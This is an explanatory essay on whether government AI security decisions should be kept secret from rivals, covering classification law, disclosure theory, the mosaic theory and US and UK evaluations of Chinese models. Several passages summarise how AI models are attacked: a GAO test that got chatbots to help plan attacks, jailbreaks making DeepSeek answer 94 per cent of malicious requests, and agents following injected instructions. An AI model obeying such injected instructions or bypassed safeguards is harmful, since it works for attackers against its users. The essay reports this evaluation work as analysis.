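# The argument that AI security decisions must stay secret to avoid tipping off rivals

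## What the argument claims and what it would keep secret

Governments make some decisions about advanced AI in secret, and one common justification is that openness would tip off rival states. If officials published their decisions and reasons, the argument goes, a competitor such as China would learn what they know about its AI programme, what they plan to do, and where their own country's laboratories are weak.

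On October 30, 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, told the non-profit Protect Democracy that it would release none of the 30 records it had found about the government's pre-release reviews of powerful AI models, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One of the records is the seven-page framework for those reviews. A White House official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified, but the government now withholds it partly because, it says, disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

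Call any choice about advanced AI that a government or a laboratory makes on grounds of national security an AI security decision. Whether to hold back a model is one, and so is whether to spy on a foreign laboratory. People who want such decisions kept secret seldom set out their reasoning in full. When the news site Semafor asked the White House why the framework was private, it got no reply, as it reported in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises about any given piece of information:

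1. The rival does not already know it (ignorance).
2. The rival could act on it (use).
3. The harm from that would outweigh the gain from openness (weight).
4. No narrower secrecy would prevent the harm (no narrower cut).

The information should stay secret if all four are true. If any is false, the argument fails for that piece of information, though there may be an unrelated reason to keep it secret, such as protecting a company's trade secrets.

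The argument assumes that the rival does not already know the fact being kept secret, but people who say this are usually estimating what another government knows. The assumption is false if a company has already published the fact or the rival's spies have stolen it. If the rival only suspects the fact, an official statement would still give its intelligence service useful confirmation, so the assumption can hold for a rumour, though less strongly.

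Officials in Beijing can use a document only if it lets them do something they would not have done anyway, such as move a facility, repair a flaw or arrest an informant.

Weighing secrecy against openness also means counting everyone else who goes without the information. Officials who hide a document from Beijing usually hide it from American researchers and allied governments as well, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) listed both among those who would have to guess how the administration means to run its reviews. The benefit of openness can also depend on timing. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) measured the value of the records in "weeks", because Congress had to decide as early as September 30 whether to renew legal protections for a related cyber-defence programme.

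The argument assumes that no narrower form of secrecy would work, and most practical disputes are about this premise. It is false whenever officials could black out a paragraph, delay publication by six months or brief a congressional committee, and still deny the rival what it needs.

### Classified and merely unpublished

Classification is the legal marking of information as secret because officials expect its release to damage national security. In the United States, presidents set most of the rules by executive order, and statutes cover only some aspects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. *Exemption 1*, a guide to public records law from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, identifies the governing order as *Executive Order 13526*, which Barack Obama signed in 2009.

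Under that order the power to classify belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials whom the president designates, and people to whom they delegate it in writing. A far wider group can apply the markings second-hand, since anyone who copies or summarises secret material into a new document must carry its marking over. There are three levels. Information is Confidential if an official can reasonably expect its unauthorised disclosure to cause "damage" to national security, Secret if "serious damage", and Top Secret if "exceptionally grave damage". At every level the official must be able to identify or describe the damage. (The "grave damage" in the October letter matches none of the three exactly.)

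The information must also fall into one of eight categories. Several clearly apply to AI: scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure, and intelligence activities, which include covert action and "intelligence sources or methods". Officials sometimes guard a fact that looks harmless because it could expose those sources and methods, which are the people, devices and techniques a government uses to gather intelligence. Suppose an American report mentions that a Chinese laboratory abandoned a training run in March, and only five people in the laboratory knew. The laboratory would learn that one of the five is leaking information or that somebody is reading their messages.

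The order requires officials to set a date or event that ends the secrecy, by default ten years away and normally no more than 25. It forbids classifying information to conceal lawbreaking or administrative error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, or to restrain competition. Officials are supposed to leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it, but this rule doesn't give anyone a right to sue.

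These rules fit the four premises only loosely. The duty to describe the damage is a version of the use premise. The premise that there is no narrower cut also has a counterpart, because officials must mark which portions of a document are secret and should move small secret parts into a separate addendum "whenever practicable". The ignorance premise has almost no counterpart, because leaked information does not automatically stop being classified. Officials may also classify a collection of individually unclassified items if together they reveal something more, a form of what lawyers call the mosaic theory. The conditions for classifying a document in the first place do not require officials to weigh the damage against what the public would gain by reading it. So an official can follow the order and still withhold something that the argument about rivals does not justify.

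Governments leave much of their unclassified material unpublished. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the June executive order behind the reviews, Executive Order 14409, classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold for covered models but not the framework. The White House official explained that material being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". This accurately describes administrative practice, but it doesn't justify secrecy, because the official named no rival and no harm.

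The difference matters when somebody requests the document under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. An agency that refuses must rely on one of the law's exemptions. Exemption 1 covers records that are "in fact properly classified", while others have nothing to do with foreign states. Among the 30 withheld records, Bot Mutiny found a draft executive order that the government identifies as the record on its legal authority for the framework. The government withholds it only under Exemption 5, which protects internal deliberations and lawyers' advice, so the argument about rivals is not a reason for withholding it. For the framework itself, the government cites Exemption 1 and two others. Agencies can classify a document after someone requests it if a senior official directs the work document by document, and this may be how a text that sounded unclassified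 in August came under Exemption 1 in October.

### The parts of a decision

Talk of keeping "a decision" secret runs together at least six things. Take an imaginary case in which a government asks a company to delay a new model because the model is too good at breaking into the software that runs power stations. Officials could conceal any of these:

- that they made the decision at all
- the rule they applied, for example that any model above a certain score on a hacking test must wait
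- their reasons, here the danger to the electricity supply
- the evidence, meaning the model's actual results
- the method, meaning the test problems and the tools the testers used
- the target, here the particular model and its maker

These would help a rival to very different degrees. Its own hackers might train on the test problems. It would learn from the rule roughly what worries Washington, which it could probably have guessed. It might infer from the delay alone that an American company has something remarkable, or learn nothing if the company had already announced the model.

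Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, drew this line between method and rule in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). He allowed that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, which is method, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works", which is rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has drawn a similar line in practice. In tests in spring 2026, it got four commercial chatbots to supply information that could help somebody plan an attack. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the office published that result and named the four products, but it withheld the prompts and techniques that had defeated the safeguards and did not say which product had done what. This example does not settle what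 intelligence agencies can safely publish, but it shows that one office could separate evidence from method on a subject as sensitive as planning attacks.

### Deep and shallow secrets

It also matters whether outsiders know that anything is missing. *Deep Secrecy*, by the legal scholar David Pozen (2010), builds on a distinction between shallow and deep secrets that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew in 1988 for dealings between private parties. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her work but doesn't know what was said, the secret is shallow. If she doesn't know that the meeting took place, the secret is deep, and it won't occur to her to ask for an explanation.

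Pozen objected that state secrets rarely divide so neatly, because some officials know everything, others know a little and most citizens know nothing. He treated depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and when they find out. His running example is a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. While only the agency's leaders and a few people in the White House know of it, the secret is very deep, partly because the group is small and partly because its members are all trained to keep quiet. If a handful of Justice Department lawyers learn of the plot, the number of people who know hardly changes, but the secret becomes shallower because the lawyers' main job is to enforce the law. American law prohibits such killings, so they may well try to stop it.

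The same illustration provides the best case for deep secrecy, because a hint is sometimes all the other side needs. If the president hints in public that he will remove the prime minister by any means, thousands of outsiders can start to guess at the method, and so can the prime minister's own intelligence service. Pozen accepted that deep secrecy can help those who keep the secret, but concluded that deep secrets are much harder to justify than shallow ones, because citizens cannot challenge a policy whose existence they don't suspect.

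By Pozen's measures, the US review framework is a fairly shallow secret, because outsiders know its title, date and length and can sue for the rest. A covert operation against a foreign AI laboratory would be close to a deep secret, but how deep depends on how broadly one describes it. Anyone may assume that states spy on each other's AI projects without suspecting a particular operation against a particular building. Pozen admitted that he could not fully resolve this difficulty. The argument about rivals therefore justifies a deep secret only if the secret's existence, and not just its contents, meets all four premises.

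### What the argument covers, and who makes it

Officials and commentators use the argument, or could use it, to justify keeping several kinds of information secret. One is assessments of rivals' AI, such as an intelligence estimate that a Chinese laboratory is four months from matching the best American model. Another is weaknesses in a country's own laboratories, for example a security review that names a data centre and describes how an intruder could shut it down. The most obvious is plans for sabotage, such as a scheme to corrupt the data on which a rival is training its next system.

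The remaining kind is results from tests of a country's own models, such as a finding that an unreleased American model can write working attacks on hospital networks. The US centre that runs such tests, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the centre, so it is unclear whether concern about rivals was a factor.

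The Trump administration holds that parts of its model reviews must stay secret because national-security tests can involve classified information. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports this position alongside the plaintiff's demands. The Daily Signal reported that defenders of the unpublished framework also say the document is still changing. That may be a fair reason to label it a draft, but it has nothing to do with tipping off China. In Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, a columnist partly defended the secrecy. He argued that the reviews give the government a head start in understanding what new models can do in cyber attack and defence, and that a government would want to keep that knowledge private. He also thought that hiding the whole process does little for public confidence.

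Jason Ross Arnold is the more interesting advocate because he distrusts official secrecy. He is a political scientist who had already published a good deal on the harms of excessive secrecy, including a book on the failures of American open-government laws, when he wrote *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) for the defence magazine War on the Rocks. The article responded to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had proposed legally requiring laboratories to disclose their safety evaluations and their plans for reducing risk. Arnold called this reasonable but far too little, because disclosure does nothing to stop a foreign intelligence service. He likened laboratories working towards advanced general AI to private nuclear facilities, and cited a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI that described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse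 a data centre.

Arnold proposes different rules for models at three levels of risk. Low-risk models would stay unregulated, with minimal disclosure. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to be transparent and submit to safety evaluations, while the state enforced secrecy for their most sensitive assets, such as new algorithms and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). For high-risk models, he wants government-audited data centres, security clearances for staff and a new classification system that makes the models and the methods for building them state secrets. This system would have to be new, or at least a much extended version of the current one, because the 2009 White House order on classification covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it, which normally excludes a company's own research.

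Arnold's proposal gives only limited support to secret decisions, for two reasons. First, nearly everything he wants to keep secret is a technical asset. He openly names the kinds of ability that should put a model in the top tier, including autonomous decision-making and strategic planning, and guarding a model's weights doesn't require hiding the rule that sorts models into tiers. Second, his evidence weakens the premise that rivals don't already know what secrecy would protect. If Chinese intelligence probably already has access to critical intellectual property, as he believes, then classifying that property now is too late, and the case for secrecy rests on what the laboratories have yet to invent. Arnold could reply that this makes the work urgent, and he would have a point about future models.

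Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) opposes this secrecy, complaining that the executive branch is deciding, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies may release their products. A coalition of more than two dozen organisations from left and right has also asked for the framework, in a letter that Semafor published first. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which helped to lead that letter, bases its case on law. Tim Harper, who works there, told CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law on these reviews. Others go further, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who objects to developing the most powerful systems in secret at all. The coalition asked only for the "parameters of the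 process", which a government could publish without revealing any test questions.

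## When publishing helps a rival and when it does not

A government that publishes the parameters of a review, or one of its test questions, harms itself only if a rival did not already know the information and can use it. Programmers and soldiers argued about this long before AI became a concern, and they adopted opposite slogans. Many programmers say there is "no security through obscurity", because outsiders who can inspect a system will find its flaws and get them repaired, while a slogan of the Second World War was "loose lips sink ships".

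### Swire's four cases

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on privacy and computer security in the Clinton White House, tried to work out when each slogan is right. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire 2004) estimates two effects. Disclosure may help attackers by revealing a weakness they would have missed, and it may help defenders by teaching them a repair or alerting more of them to the problem. Each effect can be large or small, which gives four cases. Each case has a counterpart in AI, though Swire was not writing about AI.

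- **Open source** (helps defenders much, attackers little). Suppose people on hacker forums already trade a phrase that makes chatbots drop their safeguards. Publishing it tells attackers almost nothing new, and every developer can then block it.
- **Military** (helps attackers much, defenders little). A laboratory is about to move a copy of its best model between two data centres. A thief would love to know the day, and the guards already know it.
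- **Information sharing** (helps both much). A new model finds a flaw in software that thousands of hospitals use. The hospitals need to hear about it, but criminals can exploit it on every machine that nobody has repaired yet.
- **Public domain** (helps neither much). Leading laboratories train their models on specialised chips in very large data centres, as any newspaper reader knows.

The argument about rivals assumes that all AI security decisions resemble the military case. Swire thought secrecy works best there because defenders can reliably recognise one another and a chain of command can impose better defences. Openness does more good when many outsiders must protect themselves and nobody can inform only the friendly ones or order them to act. A laboratory's guards fit the military case, but the power companies, hospitals and foreign allies that have to prepare for a model with new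 hacking abilities are mostly outsiders of this kind.

When Swire posted his paper to a mailing list for security specialists, Barry Fitzgerald complained that it caricatured both open-source advocates and the military. Fitzgerald wrote that open-source advocates demand disclosure only of programs that people have received, and that the military is more open than it advertises. Swire (2004), in *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, called this a "really thoughtful critique". If Fitzgerald is right, a company whose models must pass a government review has a stronger claim to see the rules than a stranger has to see the design of a missile.

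### What the rival can find out alone

In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Swire explained the ignorance premise with a pit. A householder digs a hole in the garden path, plants a sharpened stake in it and covers it with leaves. The trap works well against the first trespasser but stops working once somebody survives and tells his friends, so its value depends on whether attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. Hackers can do all three with little effort, and the US military at the time reported more than 10,000 attacks on its computers every month. By contrast, a trespasser can walk past a hidden camera every night without discovering it, unless the owner publishes the pictures.

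Each time a government uses a secret rule to delay one AI model and clear another, observers get a new clue about the rule. After enough releases, an analyst in Beijing could estimate the threshold without reading it. Officials can keep an informant in a foreign laboratory secret for years, but publishing a report based on the informant's work would give the secret away.

Swire also compared the hunt for software flaws to an efficient stock market, where prices already reflect what traders can find out. If thousands of skilled people are looking, a defender should assume that someone has already found any given flaw. But only a handful of people attend the meeting where officials decide to hold back a model, so the comparison is no reason to think a rival already knows the decision.

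Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, applied similar reasoning to AI research. They asked whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, which they called counterfactual possession, and whether attackers could absorb and apply it. The people who gain most from a publication are in a "Goldilocks zone," capable enough to use the result but not to discover it themselves. Publishing a deep insight helps strong researchers who had nearly reached it, while finished code mostly helps weaker ones, and a trained model helps anyone who could not afford the training.

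Shevlane and Dafoe's main example was GPT-2, an early text generator. OpenAI held back the larger versions in February 2019 because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published a copy to show that withholding the model was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe were not fully persuaded, because many groups may be able to rebuild a model from a research paper, but far fewer could have come up with its ideas. They also rejected the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and said researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

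A state with leading AI laboratories is near the top of this scale, so it learns little from a routine technical paper but may learn a lot from a rare breakthrough. But the scale applies only to things that research can discover. However good its scientists are, Beijing would need a spy, a leak or a good guess to learn which day Washington intends to act. China's technical strength therefore weakens the case for hiding ordinary science from it, but not the case for hiding plans.

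The best general argument for caution about publishing technical results comes from Shevlane and Dafoe, who doubted that the open-source slogan carries over to AI. Openness helps defenders only if there is a remedy and people can adopt it. Programmers can often patch software in weeks, but criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which is harder to fix. Nuclear engineering is an extreme case, since the blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would damage security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. They left out benefits unrelated to security, including civilian control of science, so their conclusion covers only part of the weight premise.

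### Hiding the key and publishing the design

In 1883 August Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals the system, an idea now called Kerckhoffs's principle. In a simple cipher, the writer replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Shifting the letters is the system, and the number of places is the key. An enemy can break this cipher by trying all 25 shifts, but modern ciphers have so many possible keys that no known computer could try them all. Their designers publish the system and keep only the key secret. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, draws the more general lesson that any secret is a place where security can fail, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

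CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a Princeton blog post replying to Swire, gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than designs. Users can have different keys in different places, so losing one does limited damage. And if they choose keys at random, they can calculate how much work an enemy needs to guess one, whereas nobody can calculate how long a rival will take to guess a design.

The same reply concedes that soldiers often have no key to hide. An army sending a troopship across an ocean cannot encrypt the ship and has to rely on keeping the route secret. A plan that will be used once has no key separate from its design, so Kerckhoffs's principle gives little help with it. The same is true of an operation against a foreign AI laboratory.

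A standing procedure is easier to divide into what to keep secret and what to publish. In a review of new AI models, the test questions work like a cryptographic key, because testers can replace them after a leak, though at some expense. The design is who carries out the review, what they look for and what they can order a company to do. Kerckhoffs would advise publishing the design and worrying about any review that fails once people know how it works. A developer who knows the exact threshold might train a model to score just below it, though. That would be a reason to keep the threshold from the companies under review, but it has little to do with China.

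Model weights fit the scheme badly because a laboratory must guard them like a key but can't cancel them after a theft. The thief still has a working model.

### Harmless facts in combination

Officials use the mosaic theory to classify collections of harmless items, and to withhold a single document that contains no secret because a rival could combine it with others. Suppose a planning notice mentions a large new building, an electricity company reports an unusual connection and a job advertisement asks for engineers with security clearances. None of the three matters alone, but together they might reveal the site of a secret data centre. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, points out that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact. The theory becomes a problem when governments use it as an argument for resisting requests for records, which according to Just Security they have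 done increasingly since September 2001.

A Department of Justice summary of a 1982 ruling gives a concrete example of this reasoning. A district court let the Navy withhold the total quantities of prescription drugs it supplied to the doctor's office serving Congress. Even without patients' names, a reader who knew what each drug treats could have used the totals to learn intimate details about patients. The ruling is weak authority because it concerned privacy and an appeal was pending when the department wrote its summary. But the court identified both the outside knowledge a reader would need and what the reader could learn with it.

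The government was much less specific after the attacks of 2001, when it closed every deportation hearing it labelled "special interest". The Nation's *Letter From Newark* raised the concern that the mosaic theory was becoming a rationale for ending public access to the courts. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Barbara Comstock, Director of Public Affairs* (2002) defended the closures, saying that hearings could reveal information that helps terrorists avoid detection. In *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft* (2002), a federal appeals court accepted that preventing terrorism was a compelling interest but ruled the blanket closure unconstitutional. The policy was not narrowly tailored and did not require a judge to make findings about the particular case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Detroit Free Press Inc. v. Ashcroft*. Officials could have attached the label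 to almost any immigration hearing. Two months later, another appeals court sided with the government in a similar case from New Jersey, holding that the public had no constitutional right to attend.

Pozen argued in 2005, as a law student, that the theory is by its nature especially prone to abuse, as WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts* reported. Charles Davis, a former director of the National Freedom of Information Coalition, told Defense Media Network that the theory is so ambiguous that a government can use it to withhold whatever it deems dangerous. They have a point, because any sentence might be the missing piece of some picture, and an official who doesn't have to describe the picture can withhold anything. The theory can still be true, but officials who rely on it should have to say roughly what a rival would combine with the document and what it would learn.

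Organizations can also test whether the information they publish would help a rival. Appeals judge Williams wrote in an opinion that in 1982 William Webster, then director of the FBI, described "Operation Mosaic", a test of seemingly innocuous information the bureau had released.

Language models have made it easier both to carry out the threat and to run the experiment. In *AI and Declassification*, Klein (2024) warned that China and Russia could train models on American documents, including stolen ones, to guess the redacted passages in released documents. A model can use the surrounding words and the size of each black box, which shows roughly how long the hidden passage is. If a rival has both a censored and a complete version of a document, it can teach a model how American officials censor. Klein conceded that most of the guesses might be wrong, but human analysts could check them and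 a few good ones would be worth the effort. Previously a rival needed scarce experts for this work, so it could study only some of the documents.

Klein reported no trial in which a model recovered a real secret this way, but his argument makes the factual half of the mosaic theory more plausible. It also weakens the ignorance premise. If a rival's model can assemble the picture from documents that are already public, withholding one more protects less than it used to. Agencies can run the same kind of model on a document before releasing it, as Klein recommended. If the document doesn't help the model infer anything new, officials have much less reason to withhold it on mosaic grounds, at least until better models arrive.

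Klein opposed having agencies release much less, because he thought it would come at "an intolerable cost to public trust". He preferred changes such as the Canadian practice of replacing a censored passage with a general description in square brackets, so that readers learn what kind of information is missing but can't measure the length of the passage.

### How long the harm lasts

In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will do harm. The term covers much more than information that helps rivals, since instructions for making a virus would be hazardous even in a world with no hostile states. Calling a fact hazardous also leaves open who benefits from knowing it and when the hazard ends.

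In AI, how much publication harms a government depends heavily on when its rival would have had the information anyway, because the harm comes from the rival getting it sooner. Suppose a Chinese laboratory would discover a new training method in eight months without help. If an American laboratory publishes the method now, the Chinese laboratory gets it eight months early. If the American laboratory waits six months, the Chinese laboratory gets it only two months early, but other readers also have to wait.

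Facts about a model's capabilities should become outdated quickly, because rivals catch up and newer models replace old ones. The American default of ten years' secrecy looks far too long for a score on a hacking test. A troopship's route is likewise worthless to the enemy once the ship docks. But a data centre's physical weaknesses may last as long as the building, and an informant can be in danger for decades.

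Some information becomes more useful to a rival over time. A training method that needs more chips than China has today may be practical for it in three years. Klein made a similar point about censored documents, which must withstand analysis by future models as well as present ones, and a government can't take back a document it has released. So instead of choosing a release date in advance, officials would often do better to tie release to an event, such as the repair of a flaw or the rival reaching the same capability.

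In 2013 the security blog Shostack + Friends suggested that an organisation disclose the cyberattacks it had suffered at a random time after cleaning up, and keep a random 20 to 50 per cent of them secret. Exposing their tools should deter some attackers. An attacker who read nothing about his own break-in couldn't tell whether anyone had noticed it.

### Four questions for any item

People who decide what to publish often have reasons to prefer silence. Swire argued in his 2001 draft that government agencies hide too much about computer security because they face no market test. Companies weigh competition separately from security, as Swire (2006), in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, observed, so a laboratory that cites China may be thinking of the laboratory across the street. It helps to put the same questions to everyone:

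1. **Does the rival know it?** Count what it could discover, steal or infer, as well as what somebody has published. For a rumour, ask what official confirmation would add.
2. **Can the rival use it?** Name something it would do differently. If the worry is a combination of facts, say what the other facts are.
3. **For how long?** Estimate when the rival would have learned it anyway, and name the event that would make it harmless.
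4. **Who else needs it?** Include people who must defend themselves and people who must judge the decision. Pfaff and Ripley (2024), in *Unveiling Public Safety*, point to warnings of terrorist activity and of Russia's plans to invade Ukraine as intelligence that was worth sharing.

Suppose officials are deciding whether to publish a single sentence saying that an unreleased American model broke into a simulated power station in two hours. China probably doesn't know this. It would learn that such attacks have become feasible and might hurry its own research, but it couldn't copy the attack from a sentence. The advantage would last perhaps a few months, until another model did the same, and power companies need that time to prepare. Officials should probably tell the companies first and the public soon afterwards, and keep the log of the model's commands secret until the companies have fixed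 the vulnerabilities. If the companies could do nothing to protect themselves, the case for telling them quickly would be much weaker, and the case for telling the public would have to rest on its right to judge what the government does next.

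## Assessments of rival countries' AI

If the model that broke into the simulated power station were Chinese, its makers would learn little about it from an American report, because they would already know its abilities better than anyone in Washington. But they could learn a good deal about the Americans, which is why intelligence agencies guard their assessments of rivals.

A published assessment can lead the rival to an informant, as in the earlier example of the abandoned training run. The rival can also work out which signs the analysts watch and hide them next time, or compare the assessment with the truth to see what the analysts missed. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a top-secret estimate by the U.S. Intelligence Community, listed five confirmed or possible bases for intercontinental missiles. The analysts thought they had good coverage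 of just over half of the territory where such bases were most likely. A Soviet general with a copy could have seen that every base not on the list was still hidden. The U.S. government still withholds many of the lines about how the analysts knew.

### What India learned from a photograph

The best-known example of a rival learning which signs to hide comes from India. In late 1995, American intelligence agencies detected preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. The American ambassador, Frank Wisner, demanded that India stop. When Indian officials asked why Washington expected a test, he showed them satellite imagery of vehicles and equipment moving around the site, according to *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021). Strobe Talbott, then deputy secretary of state, later confirmed that Wisner had permission to show one photograph to a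 senior official in the prime minister's office, Rediff reported.

India suspended its preparations. Three years later a new government resumed them, and this time the engineers worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual parking places by dawn. They covered the shafts with camouflage netting and the cables with sand and local plants. Scientists travelled under false names and wore army fatigues at the site, so that from above they looked like maintenance crews. India also made a minor test at a missile range more than a thousand miles away look like preparations for a much more important one, and the US reportedly turned its satellites towards it. On May 11, 1998 India set off three nuclear devices, which took the US government completely by surprise.

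Clark, who writes books on intelligence, credited the 1995 protest with giving India an excellent understanding of what American analysts looked for. In a report for Congress, *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, Best (1998) wrote only that the protest "may have" given India insight. He put much of the blame on analysts who assumed that India wouldn't do something that seemed so irrational, even though the new governing party had promised nuclear weapons in its manifesto. An official review also found that the agencies collected far more imagery than they had time to examine. So India might have surprised the United States even without the photograph.

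Wisner's disclosure also had benefits, since many observers credit the American protest with stopping the 1995 test. He could have disclosed less by protesting without showing the evidence, though Indian officials might then have denied everything. Because the conversation was private, secrecy from the American public would not have changed what India learned.

A government still has good reason to hide which signs it watches for in a rival's AI programme. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) argued that governments should build some dangerous models themselves, partly to learn which signs would reveal that someone else was building them. These signs "can guide intelligence collection and cue warnings". If a rival knew that analysts watched for, say, a sudden rise in a data centre's electricity use or well-known researchers who stop publishing, it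 could spread the work across several sites and tell the researchers to keep writing papers.

### Evidence from tests and evidence from spies

Analysts don't need spies to find out what a rival's published model can do. Several leading Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how the US testing centre, which was called CAISI until autumn 2026, tested a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. The centre copied the weights from a public website and ran the model on its own servers, so Z.ai could not see the test questions. Because the test used no informants, publishing the results put none in danger.

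Officials are right to treat evidence from informants, intercepted messages or spy satellites differently from test results. If an assessment contains both, they can publish the test results and keep the rest secret.

The published tests began with DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, after President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and publish its findings. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, issued in September 2025 by NIST, the centre's parent agency, reports a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and hacking tasks. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8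 per cent for the American models.

That December CAISI (2025) reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's. It solved 40 per cent of one set of hacking problems, compared with 73.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5, but narrowly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test.

In May 2026 CAISI (2026) used benchmark scores to estimate how many months Chinese AI was behind American AI. Its method comes from school examinations. Each model has an ability, θ, and each problem a difficulty, δ, and the chance that the model solves the problem is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated these values from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, using a scale on which an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a problem.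 DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 had more than 12 times the odds of solving any given problem. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old, and CAISI put the Chinese frontier about eight months behind the American one.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It gave models 70 hacking tasks and five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models (those available only through the developer's own service) from four months before it. AISI also tested models in a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI concluded that the leading open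 models, both Chinese, trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It warned that the simulated networks were weaker evidence because it had few of them. It also hadn't tried especially hard to get the best performance from the Chinese models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller.

Later that month the two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average Moonshot's new model reached step 17 of the same network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In 41 exercises that asked models to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser's code, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The testers ran only some of their tests. Moonshot had not yet released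 the weights, so they presumably had to use a hosted copy, which is less private because the host can record the questions.

Such tests cover only the models a rival has chosen to release. Zelikow and colleagues pointed out that a hostile state could train its own models on military or criminal data that no company has, for purposes no company would consider. Outsiders couldn't download such a model, and probably wouldn't hear of it without good intelligence.

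### What Beijing could learn from the tests

Moonshot and DeepSeek can run public benchmarks on their own models, and DeepSeek had published its own scores. The headline figure was not new either, since AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had already cited outside data that put open models four to eight months behind closed ones.

Chinese developers could learn a little from the private benchmarks, such as CAISI's PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. DeepSeek now knows that Washington doesn't believe its claim to be about two months behind. But the company can't train its next model on the questions, because CAISI kept them private.

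The Kimi K3 report may be most useful to Beijing for what it reveals about American models. The testers ran those models with the companies' outer safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities. The public can't repeat these tests because the versions available to them refuse many of the requests. So officials who want to publish a comparison also have to decide how much to reveal about their own country's models.

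Telling DeepSeek that its models are easy to hijack may also have had a drawback. CAISI found that software agents running on them were 12 times more likely than agents running on American models to follow malicious instructions slipped into their work. A spy agency might have preferred to keep the weakness secret and exploit it. But downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025, and everyone who used them was exposed to the same attack. The public's need to know seems much stronger here than the benefit of exploiting the weakness.

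AISI published its estimate for a similar reason. It described the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best models to protect themselves before criminals get something similar without safeguards. A hospital's security staff can't plan for that gap if only ministers know how long it is. Publication also let outsiders compare the two governments' figures. AISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind on its hacking tasks, while CAISI found a gap of eight months across five subjects. Both institutes described their methods, so readers can see that they were measuring different things.

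### The missile gap

American analysts in the late 1950s could not examine a Soviet missile directly, as analysts today can with some rival AI models by downloading them. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile, and within weeks it launched the first two artificial satellites. In December, American agencies concluded that the missile programme had an extremely high priority and might be a crash effort. Over the next few years many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a dangerous Soviet lead in long-range missiles.

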